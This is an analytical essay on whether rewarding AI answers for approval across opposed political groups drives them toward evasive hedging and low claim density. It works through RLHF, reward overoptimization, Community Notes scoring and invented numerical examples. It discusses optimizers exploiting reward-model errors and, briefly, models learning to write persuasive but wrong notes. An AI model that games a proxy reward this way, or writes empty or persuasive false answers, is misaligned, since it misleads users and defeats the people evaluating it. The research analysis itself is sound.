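# Does optimizing AI answers for agreement across opposed groups make them vaguer?

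## The reward, the optimizer and the suspected drift

An agreement-based reward scores an AI system's answer highly only when people from groups that usually disagree all approve of it. Developers can use it to pick the best of several drafts or to train the model that writes them. It is appealing for political questions, where an answer that pleases one side tends to annoy the other. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, already uses the same idea. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears to everyone only after raters who normally disagree have found it helpful.

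An answer can win approval from both sides without being informative, though, because saying very little is an easy way to avoid annoying anyone. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned that a note-writing model trained naively on predicted cross-group approval would quickly reach a "safe, bland optimum". Whether that happens depends partly on what people in opposed groups like to read and partly on how training turns their approval into a model's behaviour.

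### From ratings to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes much of how chatbots answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score predicting how well people would rate the answer. Finally, an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

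Raters often judge answers by comparing two and picking one. The usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and if they differ by 2, the higher-scored answer wins about 88% of the time. Raters are not asked how much an answer told them, so the scores will come to favour informative answers only if those answers win comparisons. An agreement-based reward uses the same method but predicts approval for several groups and combines the predictions into one score.

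The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same question, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that a larger n also makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors.

Optimization pressure is how hard the process pushes answers towards high reward. Researchers measure it by n or by KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256, so the divergence grows much more slowly than n.

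Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model's weights. Left alone, the optimizer would chase reward wherever it led, including into strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the price of moving away. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used β = 0.005, a low price. Lambert's reason for restraints of this kind is that the reward signal is at best a proxy for what people want.

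The proxy reward is the score the optimizer works on, and the gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so experimenters often use a second reward model as the gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to grade the answers that three other reward models had picked from n candidates, with n ranging from 1 to 405. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores, but those picks got the lowest gold scores. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

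The right gold standard for an agreement-based reward is not obvious. A vague answer that both camps approve of is a success if the standard is their real approval, gathered by asking them. It is a failure if the standard is how well a reader understands the dispute afterwards, even if the reward model predicted everybody's approval perfectly. So blandness could come from errors in the reward model, or from people actually preferring bland answers, and more rating data would help only with the errors.

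### Hedging and claim density

The suspected effect, low-content drift, is a rise in evasive hedging and a fall in claim density as optimization pressure grows. Claim density is the number of distinct checkable claims per 100 words. Hedging is wording that weakens commitment to a claim. It is warranted when it reflects real uncertainty about that claim, and evasive when the evidence supports the claim well or when the hedge applies to no particular claim.

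Hedges are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether they are justified. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts forms of "seem" and "appear", along with "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", skipping any that come just after a negation. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models to defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas and counted hedges in the defences. Defences that gave weak grounds had about 1.3 words like "might" and "could" per 100, against 0.9 in the rest, although the weakest and strongest groups were of similar length. Their scoring could detect that a model had narrowed its claim, but not whether the narrowing was justified, which they call a normative question.

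For questions with a known answer, there is a partial way round this problem, because hedges should appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), one model's claims were right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "likely" or "I believe", and 28.3% when it wrote that it was not sure. However, 67% of that model's answers had no such wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a weaker link when models hedged unprompted. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which separates right from wrong only slightly better than chance. Neither study involved rewards for agreement, so they help show how to measure drift but not whether it occurs. Disputed political questions mostly have no answer key, so the best available check for them is probably whether a hedge points to a specific uncertainty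 that a reader could look up.

Other measures of vagueness can misclassify balanced answers as vague. The 1–5 hedging scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments as hedging, so a response that sets out both sides in detail scores as heavily hedged. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of models as sources of political information, checked deliberately vague passages by asking a judge model whether the text alone revealed if a party agreed with a policy. That test suits passages meant to state a party's position, but an answer meant to explain a dispute can be full of facts without revealing a stance. Claim density avoids this problem, which is the main reason to require it as the second half of the definition.

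### One question, four answers

Take the question whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. It is one of 20 disputed issues that Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, put to people on both sides, along with AI answers to rate. Their balanced answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. An invented answer in a similar spirit might run:

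> Supporters note that the federal minimum wage has stayed at $7.25 since 2009. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that raising it to $15 would directly affect 17 million workers and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Opponents note that the same study projected 1.4 million fewer jobs and higher consumer prices. The job loss is uncertain, and an earlier estimate by the office gave a likely range of about zero to 3.7 million.

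An evasive answer of similar length:

> Raising the minimum wage is a complex issue that deserves careful thought. It could help some workers, but it may also create difficulties for some businesses. The effects would likely depend on many factors, and the overall impact is unclear. Perhaps the best approach is one that might balance the needs of workers and employers while taking local conditions into account.

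A short answer:

> A $15 minimum would directly affect 17 million workers and cost about 1.4 million jobs, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021.

And a refusal:

> I can't take a position on political questions like this one.

The counts below use the hedge list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*. A claim is any separate statement specific enough that a fact-checker could find it false. Phrases like "supporters note" do not add to the claim count.

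| Answer | Words | Claims | Claims per 100 words | Hedge words | Hedge words per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 74 | 6 | 8.1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Evasive | 61 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9.8 |
| Short | 22 | 2 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both hedge words in the balanced answer qualify a single number, and the same sentence gives its range. The range comes from CBO's *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage*, which put the chance of the number falling within it at about two in three. The six hedges in the evasive answer don't qualify any claim a reader could check. The short answer has the highest claim density of the four, so brevity alone is no sign of drift, but it leaves out a hedge that the evidence warranted. Like the evasive answer, the refusal contains no claims, but it also has no hedges. Refusals need a separate count, because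 a model that refuses more often has changed in a different way from one that gives long answers without claims. Stray and colleagues make the related point that a refusal may have no slant and still fail to win the most approval.

Fortune (2021) reported the 2021 figures, and CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* gives the $7.25. The 2021 figures are slightly out of date. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, reports a newer estimate for a later bill, with about 700,000 jobs lost on average and some 400,000 people lifted out of poverty. An up-to-date answer would need different numbers, a problem that evasive answers avoid by not making claims.

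### Where the prediction comes from

Li and colleagues were writing about a future in which language models draft Community Notes and human volunteers go on deciding which ones to publish. They proposed to feed the volunteers' ratings back into the models, and called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation data, which is a different thing and no test of the proposal.)

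In the proposed loop, volunteers rate notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a reward model trains on those ratings to predict how various types of user would rate a new note. The system combines these simulated ratings into an expected Community Notes helpfulness score, a bridging score that credits approval that raters' viewpoints do not explain. That expected score is the reward for fine-tuning the model that writes the notes. The paper favors simulating many raters over using a reward model that predicts the final score directly.

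The paper predicts that maximizing only this score would make the notes converge on one "optimally inoffensive" style. It sets out an agenda and reports no training run, so it gives a reason to look for drift but no evidence that drift happens.

Li and colleagues feared sameness most of all, a sterile mass of notes that crowds out the more expressive styles of human writers. That prediction also differs somewhat from low-content drift, because notes can be alike without being empty. A model might settle on one rigid template, a correction followed by a date, a figure and a source, and score very well on claim density while boring readers. The remedy Li and colleagues suggested, extra reward for notes that are novel in style, framing or research, also targets sameness. It might bring in new facts, or only make vague notes more varied in style.

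The same paper also describes the opposite risk. Models that optimize for helpfulness scores might become good at writing persuasive notes that are wrong but backed by what looks like solid evidence. Such notes would make more claims rather than fewer. Stray and colleagues offer a third, more optimistic guess, that seeking equal approval from opposed sides will push answers towards factuality, because each side objects to misleading arguments from the other and to weak arguments for its own. They too leave this for future work.

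X has since built something close to the proposed loop. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI writer that produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. One of its two writing models had extra training on Community Notes data, and the system keeps the best of up to three drafts from each model. By the formula above, choosing the best of three drafts gives a KL divergence of at most 0.43. This is weak optimization, though the extra training and several later filters add to it. The evaluation measures ratings, speed and volunteers' effort, but doesn't count hedges or claims.

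### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for expecting low-content drift needs all of these:

1. Adding a claim to an answer tends to cost it approval in some group.
2. The reward does not credit content enough to offset that cost.
3. More optimization magnifies the resulting tilt.
4. Emptier answers are easier for the model to reach than other routes to agreement.

Later sections test them against the evidence. Some invented numbers help to show how they fit together, and where the argument might break.

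In a hypothetical example, the reward is the lower of two groups' approval rates, and a vague answer on the minimum wage gets 60% from each. Adding the fact about people lifted out of poverty raises supporters' approval to 68% but lowers opponents' to 57%, so the reward falls from 60 to 57. An optimizer comparing those two answers keeps the vague one even though average approval rose, which illustrates the first two premises. If the answer also includes the fact about lost jobs, and that fact changes approval by the same amounts in the opposite direction, both groups end at 65%. The answer with both facts then gets a higher reward than the vague one.

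So even if every claim lowers approval in some group, the reward may still favour a full answer over an empty one, provided its claims are well matched. But approval may not simply add up across claims. Some readers might resent any mention of the other side's best fact, in which case the second claim wouldn't win back the approval lost to the first.

There is some reason to think hedges are an easy way to placate an opponent. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewards hedged claims in its guide for scoring conversations, on the theory that softened language reduces the other person's urge to argue. But the guide gives no credit for empty filler. It also describes good conversation and doesn't measure what opposed groups approve of. The theory fits the balanced answer's two hedges at least as well as the evasive answer's six.

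The last premise matters most when well-matched answers exist but the starting model seldom writes them. Suppose one draft in 50 is well matched and the reward model scores it correctly. With n = 4, only about 8% of batches contain such a draft, so a vague answer is usually selected. With n = 256, over 99% do. More optimization pressure would then correct the drift rather than worsen it, and the third premise would fail. But if the reward model scores well-matched answers too low, more sampling won't correct the error, and each increase in n gives vague answers more chances to be selected.

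## Turning the approval of opposed groups into one score

The minimum-wage example used the lower of two groups' approval rates as the reward. Developers could choose other aggregation rules, and the choice can change which answer scores best. Three invented answers to one question illustrate this. Answer P makes a strong case for one side, so 90% of group 1 approve of it but only 40% of group 2. Answer Q gives well-matched facts for both sides, and 62% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 approve. Answer R is an empty "complex issue" answer, and 58% of each group approve. Below, s₁ and s₂ are the approval rates of groups 1 and 2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

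### Mean, minimum and product

The mean is (s₁ + s₂) / 2. It gives P 0.65, Q 0.61 and R 0.58, so P scores highest. A gain in one group cancels an equal loss in the other, so the mean doesn't depend on how evenly the two groups approve.

The minimum, min(s₁, s₂), gives P 0.40, Q 0.60 and R 0.58, so Q wins. Only the less satisfied group counts.

The product, s₁ × s₂, is 0.360 for P, 0.372 for Q and 0.336 for R, so Q scores highest by a narrow margin. Added approval raises the product more when it comes from the less satisfied group. For P, one more percentage point from group 2 would add 0.009, while one more from group 1 would add only 0.004. Polis, an online tool for public consultation, uses a product of this kind. It sorts participants into clusters by how they vote on short statements, then multiplies the clusters' estimated rates of agreement to get a score called group-informed consensus.

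One formula from welfare economics covers all three rules. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used it to choose between statements that a language model had written for small groups of people who disagreed:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

u₁ to u_n are the predicted agreement of each person, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the score is the mean. The expression above is undefined at α = 1, but its limit there is the nth root of the product, which ranks answers in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the minimum. With the approval rates above, P scores higher than Q until α reaches about 0.8, after which Q scores higher.

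The formula doesn't need groups, because Bakker and colleagues trained a personalized reward model. This model takes the question, one person's written opinion and a candidate statement, and scores how likely that person is to agree with the statement. The system then generated 16 candidate statements and chose the one with the highest W (best-of-n sampling).

Bakker and colleagues tested whether changing α changed what people ended up with by asking them to rate statements selected by the mean, the product and the minimum. No rule's selections did reliably better than the others' on that rule's own measure. The only clear difference was in the wrong direction, with statements selected by the mean having higher minimum agreement than those selected by the minimum. Their partial explanation is that selecting by the mean already helped the least satisfied members most, so the rules tended to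 favour similar statements.

The training method may have contributed too. The reward model learned from pairs of statements that the same person had rated. Adding 1 to all of one person's scores leaves that person's comparisons unchanged, so the training data can't determine whether the extra 1 belongs there. The ranking by mean score also stays the same, because every statement's mean rises by the same amount. But the ranking by minimum score can change. Suppose one statement scores 1.0 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, and another scores 0.5 for both. The second statement has the higher minimum, but if we add 1 to the second person's scores, the first statement does.

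Bakker and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that scores are comparable between people. Ranking statements by their mean score within a fixed group largely doesn't require that assumption, but ranking them by their minimum score does. A developer who trained one reward model per political camp on comparisons alone would face the same problem. Asking people to approve or disapprove would give both camps the same scale, although approval may still mean more in one camp than in the other.

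### The Community Notes score

Community Notes has no list of groups either. Its algorithm works out from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the program's original title, described the model. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with "somewhat helpful" now in between at 0.5. The terms are:

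- μ, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u, the leniency of this rater.
- f_u · f_n, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. Both are positions on a line, so the product is positive when rater and note fall on the same side of zero and negative when they fall on opposite sides.
- i_n, the note's own intercept: the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

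Recommender systems use the same formula to find what will suit each user, and the viewpoint term is very useful for that. Community Notes estimates the viewpoint term but leaves it out of the score, so that the score measures how good a note looks regardless of whose side it is on. The bridging score is i_n alone. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues described, a note appeared publicly if i_n reached 0.40, counted as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and otherwise waited for more ratings.

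The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimize

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f(f_u² + f_n²)

where the penalties apply to every rater and note. Penalizing large values in this way is called regularization. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, which makes it five times as expensive to explain a rating through an intercept as through a viewpoint factor of the same size. The algorithm will therefore explain support by viewpoint where it can.

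An invented case shows the effect. Suppose that raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the line, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. Three notes get ten ratings each. Holding the raters' positions and the 0.3 fixed, the formula gives:

| Ratings | Plain average | Viewpoint factor f_n | Score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten helpful, all from raters at +1 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Ten helpful, five from each side | 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 |
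| Five helpful from +1, five not helpful from −1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Every rating of the top note is 0.7 above the prediction from μ and i_u. Because every rater is at +1, either i_n or f_n could account for the difference, and the split with the smallest penalty puts five-sixths of it into f_n. The middle note has the same plain average, but no viewpoint factor could raise its predicted ratings on both sides at once. Its i_n therefore has to account for the higher ratings, and this is the only one of the three notes that would appear.

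Regularization also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives the formula. With everything else held fixed, a note's score is the sum of its ratings, after subtracting the other three terms from each, divided by the number of ratings plus λ_i. If those adjusted ratings average 0.41, a note with five ratings scores 0.398 and stays hidden, while one with fifty scores 0.409 and appears. The effect on the score is slight, and a separate rule that ignores notes with fewer than five ratings probably matters more.

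The same pull acts on raters, which Goyal and colleagues see as a weakness. A new rater starts near zero on the line, so the algorithm treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters' opinions move i_n most. These precautions exist because real ratings are scarce. In the training loop that Li and colleagues proposed, simulated raters could supply as many ratings as the designer wanted, so the precautions would hardly lower the score of an untested draft.

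The score requires somewhat less than approval from both sides, though people often describe it that way. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that i_n ranks notes as a rater at the zero point of the line would. In their model, if the raters' positions average out to zero, this ranking matches the ranking by average rating across all raters. For example, if groups 1 and 2 are equal in size and sit at +1 and −1, the neutral rater's predicted rating is 0.65 for answer P and 0.61 for answer Q, so the bridging score ranks P higher, as the mean does.

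The score mainly corrects for one group submitting more ratings than the other. If group 1 submitted four-fifths of P's ratings, the plain average would rise to 0.80, while the neutral rater's predicted rating would stay near 0.65.

A note's quality score also depends on where the zero point of the left-right scale falls. In an example from Gamba and colleagues, note A scores 0.8 and leans left, and note B scores 0.6 and leans right. Moving the zero point one unit to the right changes A's score to −0.2 and B's to 1.6, but every predicted rating stays the same. Ratings alone therefore can't determine which note is better. Regularization resolves this by placing the zero point part of the way towards the average rater. In simulations, the further the average rater was from true neutrality, the more the algorithm overrated notes that leaned the same way. Someone who simulates raters to compute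 a reward chooses the pool of raters, and so has a large influence on what counts as neutral.

The live system also requires f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, sets minimum numbers of helpful ratings, and uses several additional scoring models, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). Unlike i_n, the limit on f_n tests directly for one-sidedness. Some of these parts are still changing. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate note scores in November 2025. The core formula has lasted, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses it with the same penalties and thresholds as in 2022.

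A single line can also miss disagreements that matter. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings with a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The one-line model also gave the divisive notes low scores, and some of them may have been worse notes. But the result means that a note can go unpublished because of a dispute that the algorithm cannot represent. A reward based on two named political groups would also miss disputes of this kind.

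The score can still be a good way to choose notes. In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Wojcik and colleagues found a reduction of 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. So notes selected for approval across viewpoints still had enough content to influence readers. This is evidence about AI answers only by analogy, because people wrote the notes to correct a post and the algorithm only chose among them, rather than pushing a writer towards a higher score thousands of times.

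### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues proposed maximum equal approval as a definition of political neutrality for AI answers. It works in two steps. The first removes every answer that some other answer beats outright. Formally, an answer y stays in if there is no alternative y′ with s₁(y′) ≥ s₁(y) and s₂(y′) ≥ s₂(y) where at least one of the two is strictly greater. The answers that stay in form the Pareto frontier, on which nobody can raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest value of an imbalance function f(s₁, s₂). Stray and colleagues list three candidates:

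- difference: |s₁ − s₂|
- ratio: |log(s₁ / s₂)|
- maximin: −min(s₁, s₂)

In theory the three functions all pick the same point on the frontier, where the two groups' approval is equal. Suppose that tiny changes of wording can shift approval by tiny amounts, so that the frontier is an unbroken curve, and that each side has some answer it likes better than the other side does. The curve slopes downwards, because along it one group can gain only if the other loses, so it crosses the line s₁ = s₂ exactly once. The difference and the log ratio are both zero at the crossing and larger everywhere else on the curve. The minimum is also highest at the crossing, because a step in either direction lowers one group's approval.

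Real systems choose from a handful of drafts, not a continuous curve, so the three scores can pick different answers. For example, a frontier might have only two answers, at (0.80, 0.55) and (0.50, 0.60). Difference and ratio both pick (0.50, 0.60) because it is more even. Maximin picks (0.80, 0.55) because its lower approval is 0.55 rather than 0.50. Its higher approval is also much better, at 0.80 rather than 0.60. Stray and colleagues used the difference in their survey and found that the choice of score had little effect on which of their eight types of answer won.

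The frontier matters for the worry about empty answers because, without it, a rule that minimized the difference could choose an answer that everybody disliked equally. In the example with P, Q and R, R has the smallest difference, zero, and is off the frontier only because Q beats it in both groups. Whether an answer is on the frontier depends on which other answers exist, so the definition can't directly score an answer on its own, as ordinary reinforcement learning needs. The obvious substitute is the minimum, the lower of the two groups' approval scores. In theory it leads to the same crossing point, even without the frontier, because any answer with a higher minimum would beat the crossing point in both groups.

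Stray and colleagues defend neutrality mostly on practical grounds. They see it as a way to keep the trust of people on both sides, so that they can keep sharing a source of information. They also appeal to John Rawls's test for fair principles, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know which side they would be on. One objection is that the sides in real conflicts are often unequal, and treating them equally can preserve the inequality. They reply that equal approval already gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side has the power.

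They also considered defining a neutral AI as one that persuades nobody, but rejected the idea because such a system would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. That is a good argument against evasive answers, but it only supports their definition, and nothing in the formula reflects it. They rely instead on the hope that each side will object to weak arguments for its own case. In the same discussion, they cite the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. That effect could reduce approval of answers that include the strongest arguments for each side, while an answer with no arguments would give neither side much to resent.

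### When a small error changes the winner

Now suppose the reward model predicts that 61% of each group will approve of answer R, when the true figure is 58%. It scores the other two answers correctly.

| Rule | P | Q | R, true | Winner | R, with error | Winner with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | P | 0.61 | P |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Q | 0.61 | R |
| Product | 0.3600 | 0.3720 | 0.3364 | Q | 0.3721 | R |
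| Maximum equal approval (difference) | 0.50 | 0.02 | off the frontier | Q | 0 | R |

For maximum equal approval, the numbers are differences, so lower is better. The error puts R back on the frontier because group 2 now seems to like it slightly more than Q, and R then wins because its difference is zero. Ratio and maximin would also select R. With two equal camps, the bridging score behaves like the mean in this example and still selects P.

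An error of just over two points is enough to change which answer the minimum and maximum equal approval pick. For the product, it takes about three points. The mean would pick R only if the error exceeded seven points, but that larger margin is entirely due to P, the one-sided answer that the other rules are meant to reject. Without P, Q and R would tie at a mean of 0.61 after the error. Rules that guard against one-sidedness are fragile here because rejecting P leaves them to choose between a full answer and an empty one with nearly the same approval.

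The minimum and maximum equal approval can also pick the wrong answer because of an error about just one group. Say the reward model scores R correctly but predicts that 57% of group 2 will approve of Q, when the real figure is 60%. Q's minimum drops to 0.57, and R wins with 0.58. R also returns to the frontier and wins on maximum equal approval. The product still puts Q ahead of R, by 0.353 to 0.336, because it counts Q's lead in group 1. But the product is vulnerable to a different error, because overestimating P's approval in group 1 by four points would make P win.

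Errors of this size seem likely, since it is hard to predict how a political group will react to a paragraph. Random errors would do little harm, because they would help full answers about as often as empty ones. The danger is that the reward model might consistently overrate empty answers or underestimate how well people take an uncomfortable fact.

Mistakes like these would also be hard to spot from approval data. When R replaces Q, real approval falls from 62% in one group and 60% in the other to 58% in both, a loss that a small survey could easily miss. Yet the reader has gone from an answer with facts for both sides to one with no facts.

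The rules can't account for that loss because approval is their only input. Two answers with the same s₁ and s₂ get the same reward, even if one makes six checkable claims and the other makes none. Gamba and colleagues suggest that ratings could be supplemented with features of the note itself, such as whether it cites sources. They propose this as a way to determine quality when ratings can't, but in a reward it would also give credit for content. It would be a crude measure of content, since a model could earn the credit by adding a link to a paragraph with no substance.

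## When an added claim costs approval

A rule that scores answers only by approval can still reward content indirectly, if people approve of answers that tell them something. The first two premises of the argument for drift are that adding a claim tends to lower approval in some group, and that this indirect reward is too weak to make up for the loss. A small model with invented numbers shows how weak the indirect reward would have to be.

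### Three numbers

Suppose an answer with no claims gets 0.5 approval from each of two groups. Adding a claim raises approval by v in both groups because the claim is informative. It also raises approval by b in the group it favours and lowers it by c in the group it displeases, so the net changes are v + b and v − c. Suppose also that the effects of several claims add up, which is a strong assumption.

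Take v = 0.05, b = 0.10 and c = 0.12. One claim moves approval to 0.65 in the group it favours and 0.43 in the other. The minimum falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so an optimizer using the minimum drops the claim. The mean rises to 0.54, so an optimizer using the mean keeps it. Now add an equally strong claim for the other side. Each group gains v twice, gains b once and loses c once, and both end at 0.58. The minimum and the mean now agree that the fuller answer is better. With a much larger c of 0.25, they agree on the empty one:

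| c | One claim: approval in each group | Minimum | Mean | Matched pair: approval in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.65 and 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.12 | 0.65 and 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.45 |

In general, a lone claim loses to the empty answer under the minimum when c > v. Under the mean, it loses only when c > 2v + b, because the two groups' changes in approval add up to 2v + b − c. A matched pair changes each group's approval by that same amount, so it loses under either rule when c > 2v + b. Maximum equal approval also rejects a lone claim when c > v, because the empty answer then stays on the frontier and gives both groups equal approval. With the values of v and b above, the thresholds v and 2v + b are 0.05 and 0.20, and the product rejects a lone claim once c passes about 0.17.

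If c lies between the two thresholds, as in the earlier minimum-wage example, scoring answers by the lowest group approval favors leaving out a lone claim but keeping a matched pair. This scoring penalizes even balanced content only when people are so offended by the other side's claim that two facts and a good point for their own side can't make up for it.

The mean would be just as happy with two claims for the same side. They would give 0.80 and 0.36, which also average 0.58.

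Pairs are also less robust than the table suggests, because one group may be more sensitive than the other. If c is 0.12 in group 1 but 0.24 in group 2, the pair scores 0.58 in group 1 and 0.46 in group 2. It still beats the empty answer on the mean, but not on the minimum.

### Opposed values and lopsided facts

On a question of values, an answer can usually include a second claim that supports the other side. If someone asks whether to raise the minimum wage, the answer can give a good argument for each side. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues like this, asking for instance whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether climate change is occurring.

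When the evidence on a factual question favours one side, the model has no equally strong, honest claim to offer for the other. It can be vague, state the fact and lose approval, or add a weak or misleading claim for the other side. The third option is false balance, which *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* defines as making two sides look more evenly matched than they are on the evidence. The paper's example is a planned coal mine in Cumbria, whose supporters started a debate the evidence didn't warrant about the mine's supposed benefits for the climate.

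Which option wins depends on whether the misleading claim fools readers. Suppose the evidence favours group 1's view and the original numbers still apply. If readers are fooled, the misleading claim works as well as an honest one. If they object, suppose the claim gains no approval for being informative, but still raises approval by 0.10 in group 2 and lowers it by 0.20 in group 1.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Minimum | Mean |
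|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True claim alone | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| True and misleading claims, readers fooled | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| True and misleading claims, readers object | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

If false balance fools readers, both rules select it. If readers object to it, the mean selects the true claim, but the minimum selects the vague answer. This is a problem for Stray and colleagues' hope that people's objections to misleading arguments will push answers towards factuality. The objections remove false balance here, but under the minimum they don't bring the fact back. That would require c to fall below v in the group that dislikes the fact.

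Stray and colleagues also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. If so, honest pairs of claims may exist more often than the table implies. An answer could present the evidence for man-made warming alongside a well-sourced estimate of what carbon taxes would cost. Both claims would be true, though the user may have asked only about warming.

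Weight-of-evidence reporting is a journalistic version of accepting the loss of approval. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes it as mentioning the contrasting positions but giving each a weight that matches its support. In the model, such a mention would have to regain more than 0.07 of approval from group 2, without lowering group 1's approval too much, for the answer to score higher than the vague one under the minimum.

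The loss may also be smaller than a developer might fear. *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (2014) compared news that settled a factual dispute with news that only reported what each side said. Settling the dispute corrected readers' beliefs and raised their opinion of the article's quality, which suggests a fairly large v for a clear verdict. But the minimum depends on readers whose side lost, and their opinion could have fallen even though opinion rose overall.

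### What governments do to climate summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has an approval process that comes close to scoring factual text by its least satisfied reader. The IPCC publishes a summary for policymakers with each report. Member governments go through the summary sentence by sentence with the scientists who wrote it, and approve it by consensus.

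*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all of them grew, by 17% to 53%. If vetoes mostly removed content, the summaries should have shrunk. For one summary, Mach and colleagues also classified the purpose of all 886 revisions. In the final session with governments, the changes tended towards policy relevance, fuller examples and explanation. Changes to how strongly a finding was qualified made up about 6% of the purposes, compared with 5% in the scientists' earlier round of revisions. The study counted words and purposes, not claims, but the added examples make a general loss of content seem unlikely.

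The cuts came where the material was politically sensitive and agreement failed. A section on international cooperation went from 677 words to 233. One summary lost three figures on emissions that grouped countries by region or income, and another lost a box on matters relevant to the UN climate convention. But sensitive material often got longer, including a similar box in a different summary, which grew by a third.

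A claim that some governments oppose may be expanded, weakened or left out. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a finding that linked warming to cumulative CO₂ emissions. *Changing climate change* reports that it was the last part of the summary to win approval. The scientists had expected resistance and had made sure beforehand that they had backing for each sentence of the underlying chapter. By Mach and colleagues' count, the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. In 1995, delegates from major oil exporters objected to calling human influence on the climate "appreciable", and after two days of argument the text said "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account is retold in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. When Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause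 of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

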